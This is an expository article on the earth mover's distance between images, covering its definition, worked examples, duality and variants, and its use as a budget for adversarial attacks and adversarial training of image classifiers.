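# Earth mover's distance for comparing images: what it measures, how it is computed, and its use as an adversarial threat model

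## Images as distributions, and adversarial examples

The earth mover's distance measures how far apart two distributions are. If each distribution is thought of as a heap of earth spread over some space, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. Around 2000, computer vision researchers used it to search photo collections for pictures that look alike. Since 2019 they have also used it to limit how an attacker may change an image when trying to fool a machine-learning system. Both uses require representing an image as a distribution, and there are two standard ways to do that.

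### Colours in bins, or mass on pixels

A strip of four grey pixels might have intensities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

One option is a histogram, which divides the range of grey values into intervals, called bins, and counts the pixels in each. For colour images, the bins are small regions of a three-dimensional colour space. A histogram does not record position, so reversing the strip to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) leaves its histogram unchanged. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000), in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, give the example of two photographs, one of a blue sky above a green field and one of a blue lake below green treetops, which may have nearly the same colours in nearly the same amounts.

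The other option is to treat each pixel's intensity as mass located at that pixel. *A Unified Approach to the Change of Resolution* (Peleg, Werman and Rom, 1989) describes a pixel of grey level 5 as five white pebbles stacked at one location. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) scales the intensities to add up to 1, as those of the strip already do. The strip and its reverse are now different distributions, since most of their mass is at opposite ends. The scaling discards overall brightness, so a copy of the strip at half the intensity becomes the same distribution as the original.

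Retrieval research mostly used histograms and other summaries of colour or texture. Rubner and colleagues preferred to measure distance between colours because psychologists had already measured how different two colours look to people. They also tried a five-dimensional space, with three coordinates for colour and two for position, in which sky and lake can be distinguished by where they appear in the image. Adversarial research uses mass on pixel positions, which suits attacks on systems that take raw pixels as input.

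### Pixelwise norms

The usual way to compare two images is simpler than any of this: subtract one from the other pixel by pixel and boil the differences down to a single number. The ℓp norm of a list of differences v is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute differences. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance, and as p grows without limit it approaches the largest single difference, written ℓ∞. Here are three ways to change the strip 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1:

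| Changed strip | Differences | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.1, −0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.2, +0.2, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | −0.2, 0, 0, +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.2 |

The ℓ1 norm is the same for all three changes. The ℓ∞ norm is smallest for the first, which spreads the change thinly, and ℓ2 falls in between. Every ℓp norm gives the last two rows the same value, even though 0.2 of the mass moves to the next pixel in one and across the whole strip in the other. The earth mover's distance is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the short move and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the long one.

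Comparing histograms bin by bin has the same problem. Two nearly identical shades that fall on either side of a bin boundary count as entirely different, as Rubner and colleagues point out.

### From Monge to image retrieval

The problem underlying earth mover's distance dates to 1781, when the French mathematician Gaspard Monge studied how to carry soil from excavations to embankments at the least cost. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) describes it as a worker shoveling a pile of sand into a prescribed shape with as little effort as possible. Monge required everything at one point to go to a single destination, so some problems had no solution. For example, a heap at one point could not fill two holes. In 1942 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich removed this restriction by letting the mass at a point split between several destinations. According to Vershik's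 *Kantorovich Metric*, Kantorovich made the connection to Monge only in a later note, and researchers in other fields kept rediscovering the same distance until it had about a dozen names.

Vision researchers came to the earth mover's distance through matching. Werman, Peleg and Rosenfeld (1985), in *A distance metric for multidimensional histograms*, split two histograms into their individual entries and paired these to minimize the total distance between partners. Four years later, Peleg and colleagues applied the idea to pixel positions instead of histogram bins to compare pictures of different resolution, such as a greyscale photograph and a finer-grained version made only of black and white dots.

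A small example from Peleg and colleagues shows the effect of taking pixel positions into account. Each of three pictures has a line of three white pixels through the centre of a 3×3 grid. One line is diagonal, and the other two are horizontal and vertical. Ordinary vector distance is the same between every pair of pictures. The matching cost is 4 between the diagonal and either of the other lines, but 4√2 (about 5.7) between the horizontal and vertical lines, so it is higher for the larger rotation. (Each white pixel that moves swaps places with a black one, which doubles the matching cost.) Peleg and colleagues acknowledged that their distance took a great deal of computation.

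Rubner and colleagues reduced the computation by moving mass in large chunks instead of pebble by pebble, and by going back to colour. They summarised each photograph as a short list of dominant colours and the share of the image that each one covers, with an average of 8.8 colours per photograph in their collection of 20,000. They also popularised the name "earth mover's distance", which they credit to a 1994 suggestion by Stolfi. Position had become optional in this line of work, and it became central again only with the research on adversarial examples.

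### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its answer is the most probable class. The experiments repeatedly use three collections of labelled images. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels in size. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet, in its usual form, has photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers commonly crop and shrink the photographs to 224×224 pixels.

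Treating pixel values as mass suits MNIST better than the other two datasets. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that MNIST pixels are close to binary, either "ink" or "no ink". Moving mass in an MNIST image is therefore roughly like moving ink.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see were often enough. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why with a simple case. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of its pixels, and the average size of a weight is m. If an attacker shifts each of n pixels by ε, in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by ε·m·n, but the ℓ∞ norm of the change is only ε. Shifting 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each therefore has the same effect as shifting one pixel of average weight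 by 100, which is more than a pixel's range allows. Deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of one simple classifier to 99.9%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel could make a strong ImageNet network misclassify images.

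### Why a threat model needs a distance

These figures mean little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any wrong answer or a particular one. They advise defenders to assume the worst case, a "white-box" attacker who knows the classifier and its defence completely.

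Researchers use a distance to define the attacker's capabilities. An attacker with no limits could paste a photograph of a dog over a photograph of a cat, and a classifier would be right to label the result "dog". Researchers therefore fix a distance D and a budget ε, and allow only images x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original. These images form a ball around x. This approach assumes that changes within the budget do not change the true class, and whether that holds depends on D. A poor choice of D can allow changes that alter what the picture shows, or rule out harmless ones such as shifting the whole image by one pixel.

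The budget also makes a claim of robustness testable. If a defence promises to withstand changes of ℓ2 norm up to 1.5, an attack that uses larger changes may well be informative, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as breaking the defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) still describes the limit as typically a bound on a distance, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models. The warning applies to the earth mover's distance, since we can infer little about accuracy under an earth mover's budget from accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget. A budget of 0.1 in ℓ∞ lets every pixel change by 0.1, while a budget of 0.1 in earth mover's distance lets a tenth of the mass move by one pixel.

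Most work has used ℓp norms for the distance D. Carlini and colleagues call that choice highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but defend it because the norms are precise and because a classifier that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. That seems right, but it applies only to classifiers that fail the ℓp test. One that passes may still break when an attacker moves mass around, and we can find that out only by testing with a different distance.

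### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Finding an image inside the ball that the classifier mislabels is an optimisation problem. The loss is a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The gradient of the loss shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss.

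Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step, shifting every pixel by ε in the helpful direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps. (Attackers go uphill on the loss, in spite of the name.) Each round has two parts:

1. Move the image a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
2. If the result lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest image inside. This is the projection.

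Projecting onto the ℓ∞ ball is simple. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the step size is 0.07, and a pixel starts at 0.4. One step up brings it to 0.47 and a second to 0.54, which is over the limit of 0.5, so the projection sets it to 0.5. The update is x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = proj(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α·sign(∇L)), where α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted a gradient-based search for adversarial examples from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. The result is decent evidence for ℓ∞ balls, the only kind they searched in those experiments, but a failed attack never proves that a stronger one would fail too. For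 example, the defence defensive distillation seemed to cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5% until Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks that succeeded every time.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. For each training image, run the attack against the classifier as it currently stands, then update the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked image in place of the original. Repeat over the whole training set, with fresh attacks each time, because the old ones go stale as the classifier changes. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two levels,

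min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in the ball of L(θ, x′, y) ],

where θ stands for the parameters and y for the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. If one could solve the inner problem exactly and bring the loss close to zero, no allowed change would fool the classifier on the data in question. In practice the attack only approximates the maximum, so the guarantee is lost and what remains is an empirical result.

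Those results were still a large improvement. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mix of clean images and images altered by their one-step attack, which cut the error rate on attacked MNIST images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained with the many-step attack and reported accuracy under attack of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, both for changes bounded in ℓ∞.

The recipe works with any ball that one can project onto, not just an ℓ∞ ball, and Mądry and colleagues named richer notions of visual similarity as a direction for future research. In 2019, Wong and colleagues replaced the norm with the earth mover's distance over pixel positions. Although this substitution is simple to write down, it makes projection much harder. Projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball means clipping each pixel, whereas even measuring the earth mover's distance between two images requires solving an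 optimisation problem.

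## The definition of the earth mover's distance

That optimisation problem is a linear programme, meaning that the unknowns enter both the quantity to minimise and the constraints only as weighted sums. Take two images x and z with n pixels each, both scaled to a total mass of 1. The earth mover's distance between them is

W(x, z) = min over Π of Σᵢ Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ,

subject to

- Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every i and j,
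- Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i,
- Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ for every j.

Here xᵢ is the mass on pixel i of the first image and zⱼ is the mass on pixel j of the second. Π is the transport plan, an n × n table whose entry Πᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j. Mass on the diagonal stays where it is. Cᵢⱼ is the ground distance, the work needed to move one unit of mass from i to j. The row constraints make the plan account for all the mass x has on each pixel, and the column constraints make it deliver exactly the mass z has on each pixel. Without the first constraint, a plan could move negative amounts of mass and make the total work negative.

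At least one plan always exists, because setting Πᵢⱼ = xᵢzⱼ satisfies the constraints. This plan divides the mass of each pixel among all destinations in proportion to z, which usually takes much more work than necessary.

### A worked example on four pixels

Let x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and z = (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4), with neighbouring pixels one unit apart. Pixel 1 has 0.3 too much, pixel 3 has 0.1 too much, and pixel 4 is short by 0.4. One plan sends both surpluses straight to pixel 4:

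| From \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column sum | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The cost is 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0. The plan Πᵢⱼ = xᵢzⱼ would cost 1.4.

To see that no plan costs less than 1.0, consider the boundary between pixels 1 and 2. To its left, x has 0.5 and z has 0.2, so at least 0.3 must cross it. The same reasoning applies at every boundary, and a unit of mass that travels three pixels crosses three boundaries. The least possible work is therefore the sum of the amounts that have to cross:

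W(x, z) = Σₖ |(x₁ + … + xₖ) − (z₁ + … + zₖ)|.

| Up to pixel | Total in x | Total in z | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1.0, which is the cost of the plan above, so that plan is optimal. Another optimal plan, also with a cost of 1.0, moves 0.3 from pixel 1 to pixel 2, 0.1 from pixel 2 to pixel 3, 0.2 from pixel 2 to pixel 4, and 0.2 from pixel 3 to pixel 4.

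For unevenly spaced positions, one multiplies each difference by the gap to the next position, as Rubner and Tomasi prove in *Perceptual Metrics for Image Database Navigation*. If pixel 4 were five units from pixel 3, the distance would be 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. The formula works only in one dimension, because the pixels of a two-dimensional image have no single left-to-right order, so "the total so far" has no clear meaning, and mass can go around a boundary in more than one way.

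### When the distance is a metric

A distance is a metric if it is symmetric, is zero only between identical images, and satisfies the triangle inequality W(x, z) ≤ W(x, y) + W(y, z), meaning that a detour through a third image y is never shorter. The earth mover's distance is a metric if the ground distance is a metric and the images have equal mass. Because of the triangle inequality, an attacker who makes two changes of 0.05 each stays within a budget of 0.1, and a search engine can rule out two photographs known to be close together if the query is far enough from one of them.

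The distance is symmetric, because swapping the rows and columns of a plan from x to z gives a plan from z to x at the same cost. It is zero if the images are identical, since all the mass can stay where it is, and positive if they differ, since some mass has to move and every move has a positive cost.

The triangle inequality takes more work. Suppose that P is the best plan from x to y and Q is the best plan from y to z. We can compose them into a plan R that goes directly from x to z:

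Rᵢₖ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ Qⱼₖ / yⱼ,

leaving out any pixel j where yⱼ = 0. In words, mass from different sources mixes at the intermediate pixel j, and each destination receives the same mixture.

For example, let y = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0), which is x with 0.3 moved from pixel 1 to pixel 2. Q turns y into z by sending 0.3 from pixel 2 and 0.1 from pixel 3 to pixel 4. Pixel 2 of y holds 0.6, of which 0.3 came from pixel 1, and Q sends half of the 0.6 to pixel 4. R therefore sends 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.15 from pixel 1 to pixel 4.

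R has the right row and column sums, so its cost is at least W(x, z). The ground distance satisfies dᵢₖ ≤ dᵢⱼ + dⱼₖ, and so

W(x, z) ≤ Σ (Pᵢⱼ Qⱼₖ / yⱼ) dᵢₖ ≤ Σ (Pᵢⱼ Qⱼₖ / yⱼ)(dᵢⱼ + dⱼₖ) = Σ Pᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ + Σ Qⱼₖ dⱼₖ = W(x, y) + W(y, z),

where each sum runs over all the pixels that appear in it. In the example the two legs cost 0.3 and 0.7, which is exactly the direct distance of 1.0, because y lies on the way. A detour that first heaps all the mass on pixel 1 would cost 0.7 + 1.7 = 2.4. Rubner and colleagues used this kind of composition to prove the result for colour signatures.

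### The dual: the largest difference in average value

Any plan gives an upper limit on the distance. Lower limits come from a second optimisation problem, the dual, which has the same answer. To derive it, attach a number fᵢ to each row constraint and gⱼ to each column constraint, and write the original problem as

min over Π ≥ 0 of max over f, g of Σ Cᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ + Σ fᵢ (xᵢ − Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ) + Σ gⱼ (zⱼ − Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ).

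If a plan breaks a constraint, some choice of f or g makes this expression as large as one likes, so the minimum has to obey the constraints. In a linear programme with a finite optimum, the minimum and maximum can trade places. Doing that and collecting the terms in Π gives

max over f, g of Σ fᵢ xᵢ + Σ gⱼ zⱼ + min over Π ≥ 0 of Σ (Cᵢⱼ − fᵢ − gⱼ) Πᵢⱼ.

The inner minimum is zero if fᵢ + gⱼ ≤ Cᵢⱼ for every pair, and minus infinity otherwise. The dual problem is therefore to maximise Σ fᵢ xᵢ + Σ gⱼ zⱼ subject to fᵢ + gⱼ ≤ Cᵢⱼ.

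Peyré and Cuturi explain this in terms of prices. A company has to ship goods from warehouses to factories, and a contractor offers to do it for a fee of fᵢ per unit collected at warehouse i and gⱼ per unit delivered to factory j. The company accepts only if the fees on every route are at most Cᵢⱼ, its own cost of shipping a unit from i to j, so fᵢ + gⱼ ≤ Cᵢⱼ. The contractor's bill can then never exceed the cost of the company's cheapest plan, and the two are equal when the contractor chooses the fees that maximize the bill.

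If C is a metric d, a single function can replace the two lists of fees. Given any allowed f and g, let φᵢ be the smallest value of dᵢⱼ − gⱼ over all j. Then:

1. φᵢ ≥ fᵢ, because fᵢ ≤ dᵢⱼ − gⱼ for every j.
2. −φⱼ ≥ gⱼ, because taking i = j in the definition gives φⱼ ≤ 0 − gⱼ.
3. φᵢ − φₖ ≤ dᵢₖ, by the triangle inequality for d.

Replacing f with φ and g with −φ therefore never lowers the bill, and the third point shows that the new fees are allowed. What remains is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula,

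W(x, z) = max over φ of Σ φᵢ (xᵢ − zᵢ), subject to |φᵢ − φⱼ| ≤ dᵢⱼ.

The constraint limits the slope of φ to at most 1. Since each image has a total mass of 1, Σ φᵢ xᵢ is the average value of φ over the mass of x. The distance is therefore the largest difference between the two images' averages that any such φ can produce.

For the worked example, let φ = (3, 2, 1, 0), each pixel's distance from the right-hand end. The average of φ is 2.3 for x and 1.3 for z, and the difference of 1.0 confirms the answer. More than one plan was optimal because an optimal plan uses only routes along which φ falls by the full distance travelled, and every move to the right does this. Any plan that never moves mass to the left therefore moves it an average distance of 1.0.

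The best φ is often not a straight slope. For example, suppose mass split equally between the two middle pixels, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), moves to the two ends, (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). The average position does not change, so a straight slope gives a difference of zero. But φ = (0, 1, 1, 0) averages 1 before the move and 0 after, and this difference equals the distance, 1.0.

If the ground distance is the length of the shortest path through neighbouring pixels, slopes only need to be checked between neighbours, as Peyré (2025) shows in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*. The original problem can then be written using only the flow between neighbouring pixels.

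The dual also gives a shorter proof of the triangle inequality. For any φ allowed in the dual, the difference in average value between x and z is the difference between x and y plus the difference between y and z, which are at most W(x, y) and W(y, z) respectively. Golse (2023), in *A Duality-Based Proof of the Triangle Inequality for the Wasserstein Distances*, extended this approach to all p-Wasserstein distances, partly because there is no known general way to compose plans for quantum versions of the distance.

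The formula implies that if a classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels, moving mass within a budget of ε changes that sum by at most ε times the steepest slope of the weights between any two pixels. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the largest possible change depends instead on the sum of the weights' absolute values. A classifier with large weights that vary smoothly across the image can therefore be fragile under ℓ∞ but robust under the earth mover's distance. The reverse can be true of a classifier with small weights that alternate in sign between neighbouring pixels.

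### Choices that change the number

An earth mover's distance of 0.1 can mean different things in different papers, partly because the ground distance varies. On a pixel grid, Wong and colleagues use the straight-line distance between pixels, whereas Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, use the city-block distance, which counts horizontal and vertical steps. Moving 0.1 of the mass to a diagonal neighbour gives an earth mover's distance of about 0.14 with the straight-line distance and 0.2 with the city-block distance. The city-block distance is at most √2 times the straight-line distance, so Levine and Feizi divide their guarantees by √2 to compare them with the results of Wong and colleagues.

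Ground distances between colours vary more. Rubner and colleagues work in CIE-Lab, a colour space designed so that short straight-line distances match how different two colours look. In some experiments they replaced the distance d with 1 − e^(−αd), where α is a constant that sets the scale. This version levels off at 1, so a few wildly different colours cannot dominate the comparison of two otherwise similar images, and it is still a metric. For searching real photographs, however, they went back to the plain distance, which was faster to compute and found more of the relevant images. To include position, they used the ground distance

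√((ΔL)² + (Δa)² + (Δb)² + λ((Δx)² + (Δy)²)),

where L, a and b are the colour coordinates, x and y are the position, and λ sets how much position matters.

The power p is another choice. The p-Wasserstein distance charges dᵖ for moving a unit of mass a distance d, and then takes the p-th root of the total:

Wₚ(x, z) = (min over Π of Σ Πᵢⱼ dᵢⱼᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, one long move counts the same as several short moves whose lengths add up to it. A higher p gives long moves more weight. In the worked example with p = 2, the plan that sends 0.3 across the whole strip has a total of 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The plan with shorter moves has a total of 1.4 and is now the only optimal plan. As p grows without limit, only the longest move matters.

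| Version | Distance between x and z |
|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1.0 |
| p = 2, without the root | 1.4 |
| p = 2, with the root | 1.18 |
| p → ∞ | 2 |

Papers on adversarial examples often leave out the pth root. Levine and Feizi define the p-Wasserstein distance without it, following the notation of Wong and colleagues, who minimise Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ for any cost table C. The root makes no difference when p = 1, which both papers use for most of their results. When p = 2, a budget of ε = 0.1 lets 10% of the mass move by one pixel without the root, but only 1% with it, because the sum under the root must then stay within 0.1² = 0.01.

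Leaving out the root also breaks the triangle inequality for p above 1. If all the mass sits on one pixel and p = 2, the version without the root gives 4 for moving it two pixels at once, but 1 + 1 = 2 for moving it one pixel twice. Peyré and Cuturi point out that for p below 1, the version without the root is the metric instead.

Some papers also rescale the budget. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) lists budgets as ε multiplied by the number of pixels, with values from 5 to 1,000. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, a listed budget of 100 means an ε of about 0.13.

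For colour images, the definition must also specify whether mass can change colour. Wong and colleagues allow mass to move only within the red, green and blue channels. The distance is then the sum of three separate transport distances, and each channel keeps its total mass. A single pixel therefore cannot change from red to green, however large the budget, unless other pixels offset the change in each channel's total. With the colour signatures of Rubner and colleagues, the same change gives a small distance, because it moves only one pixel's share of the mass from red to green, while rearranging all the pixels gives a distance of zero. A small distance under one convention is therefore almost no guide to the distance under the other.

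### Images with unequal mass

If x has more mass than z, no plan can satisfy both the row and column constraints. Rubner and colleagues wanted to allow this case because someone searching for photographs may care about only part of the picture. Rubner and Tomasi give the example of a query for 20% pink, 40% green and any colours for the rest.

To handle unequal totals, they replace the equalities with inequalities, so that no source sends more than it has and no destination receives more than it can hold. The plan must still move as much mass as the smaller total, because otherwise the plan with the least work would be to move nothing. They then divide the work by the mass moved, since otherwise small queries would look close to everything. An equivalent method is to add a dummy destination that absorbs the surplus with no work. *Code for the Earth Movers Distance (EMD)*, a C implementation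 from 1998, also divides by the smaller total and includes an example in which the totals are 1 and 0.9.

This partial matching is not a metric. Consider three strips: P = (0.5, 0, 0, 0), Q = (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) and R = (0, 0, 0, 0.5). All of P fits inside Q, so the distance between them is zero, although they are different images. The same is true of Q and R. But going from P to R means moving everything by three pixels, so that distance is 3, which violates the triangle inequality because the distances from P to Q and from Q to R add up to zero. Rubner and colleagues accept this, noting that the psychologist Amos Tversky had argued that human judgements of similarity are not metric either. That is a fair defence for search, where a query for "some zebra stripes" should match a picture that also contains grass. But partial matching would be a poor way to limit an attacker, who could add any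 amount of new mass to an image without increasing the distance.

Rubner and Tomasi describe two further variants. One matches only a chosen fraction of the lighter side, which makes the distance less sensitive to outliers. The other forbids moves longer than a limit τ and measures the share of mass left unmatched. In the worked example with τ = 1, pixel 4 can receive only the 0.2 on its neighbour, so 0.2 of the mass is left unmatched.

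Later variants penalize leftover mass instead of ignoring it. In the dual, if the masses differ, adding a constant to φ leaves its slope unchanged but can raise Σ φᵢ (xᵢ − zᵢ) without limit, with the constant's sign depending on which image is heavier. The flat norm, which Peyré describes, prevents this by also requiring |φᵢ| ≤ 1. In transport terms, this lets a plan delete or create mass at a penalty of 1 per unit. An optimal plan never moves mass more than two pixels, because deleting it and recreating it at its destination adds a penalty of only 2 per unit. For the three strips, the flat norm gives 0.5 between P and Q, 0.5 between Q and R, and 1.0 between P and R, so the triangle inequality holds again.

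A more general approach, unbalanced optimal transport, drops the row and column constraints and adds penalties for breaking them:

min over Π ≥ 0 of Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + τ D(row sums, x) + τ D(column sums, z).

D measures the mismatch between what the plan moves and what the images contain, and τ, previously a limit on distance, now sets how heavily that mismatch is penalized. If D is total variation, the sum of absolute differences, the plan tends to either move a piece of mass or discard it. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ (a log(a/b) − a + b) for moved amounts a and prescribed amounts b, the plan tends to shrink or enlarge masses smoothly. With either penalty, raising τ makes the plan transport more of the mass.

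Whether the result is a metric depends on both the penalty and the cost. With the total variation penalty, it is a metric when the cost is the plain ground distance. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the square root of the minimum is a metric for some costs, such as the squared distance d² when the points lie in a Euclidean space, as pixel positions do. The most common choice is −log cos²(d), with d capped at π/2, which gives the Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao distance. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Levine and Feizi need these variants, because they scale every image to a total of 1.

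## What the distance counts as a small or large change

Unlike pixelwise norms, the earth mover's distance depends on how far mass moves, so the two can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders.

### Shifting and greying six pixels

Wong and colleagues illustrate this by either shifting a six-pixel picture by one pixel or turning it greyer. The numbers below are for a single row with a bright left half, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0).

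| Change | New row | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift right by one pixel | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Spread evenly | 1/6 on every pixel | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 1.5 |

Each distance is the sum of the mass that crosses each boundary between neighboring pixels. For the shift, 1/3 of the mass crosses each of the first three boundaries, so the distance is 1. For the even spread, the amounts are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to 1.5. Moving half the mass three pixels, or halfway across the row, gives the same distance.

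The shift is the larger change in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and the smaller one in ℓ1 and earth mover's distance. The gap in earth mover's distance widens in longer rows. If the left half of a 100-pixel row is bright, shifting it by one pixel still gives a distance of 1.0, but spreading its brightness evenly across the row gives 25. In ℓ∞ the shift is twice as large as the spread at any length, but in ℓ2 the spread is the larger change in rows of more than eight pixels. The example therefore reliably contrasts earth mover's distance only with ℓ∞, the norm Wong and colleagues had in mind.

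### Translation costs exactly its length

If a whole image moves by a vector t and no mass leaves the frame, the earth mover's distance between the old and new images is ‖t‖, the length of t.

It cannot be more, because one possible plan moves every unit of mass by t, and the total mass is 1. To see that it cannot be less, let pᵢ be the position of pixel i. The centroid of an image x is Σ xᵢpᵢ, the average position of its mass. For any transport plan Π from x to z,

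Σ Πᵢⱼ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ ≥ ‖Σ Πᵢⱼ (pᵢ − pⱼ)‖ = ‖Σ xᵢpᵢ − Σ zⱼpⱼ‖.

The inequality holds because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. The equality follows from the row and column sums of the plan. Every plan's mass-weighted travel distance is therefore at least the distance between the two centroids, and a translation by t moves the centroid by t.

In *The Earth Mover's Distance*, Cohen and Guibas (1997) prove this centroid bound for any ground distance that comes from an ℓp norm, including the city-block distance.

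The bound is exact whenever all the mass moves in the same direction. This is true of both six-pixel changes, which move the centroid from position 2 to positions 3 and 3.5, respectively. For other changes, the bound can be useless. A symmetric blur or a rotation about the centroid changes the image but leaves the centroid in place, so the bound is zero.

When a shape moves across a black background, a pixelwise norm of the change depends on how far the shape moves only while its old and new positions overlap.

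If mass leaves the frame, the earth mover's distance can be smaller than the shift. Suppose a uniformly grey image moves right by t pixels, black pixels fill the gap, and we scale the total mass back to 1. The mass then lies evenly over the rest of the frame, so its centroid has moved by t/2, which is also the earth mover's distance.

The distance an object's movement produces also depends on how bright the object is relative to its background. If a white square covering 10% of a black frame moves by t, the distance is t, because the square holds all the mass. If we swap black and white, the same movement produces a distance of only t/9. The pixel differences change only in sign, but the image now has nine times as much mass, so normalizing the total mass to 1 makes the differences nine times smaller. A person would presumably see the two movements as equally large.

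### Measured distances for translation, rotation and blur

*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* reports how far three common changes move an image, averaged over the full MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set. The ℓ2 values are in pixel intensities and the earth mover's distances are in pixels of travel, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Change | MNIST, ℓ2 | MNIST, earth mover's | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, earth mover's |
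|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by 5% of the width | 5.2 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Translation by 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 61.6 | 2.0 |
| Translation by 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 | 82.6 | 3.7 |
| Rotation by 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 0.8 |
| Rotation by 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 1.6 |
| Rotation by 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 | 71.4 | 2.8 |
| Gaussian blur, 3 pixels wide | 3.2 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| Gaussian blur, 5 pixels wide | 5.5 | 1.0 | 25.4 | 1.6 |
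| Gaussian blur, 7 pixels wide | 6.5 | 1.6 | 31.3 | 2.2 |

The earth mover's distance grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change, while ℓ2 grows more slowly. Making the translation four times as long multiplies the earth mover's distance by about four on both datasets but only doubles ℓ2.

The ℓ2 norm and earth mover's distance also rank changes differently. On CIFAR-10, the widest blur has a smaller ℓ2 norm than the shortest translation, but its earth mover's distance is more than twice as large. One reason is that a small translation shifts the sharp edges and fine texture in photographs, which changes many pixels by a lot but moves mass only a short distance.

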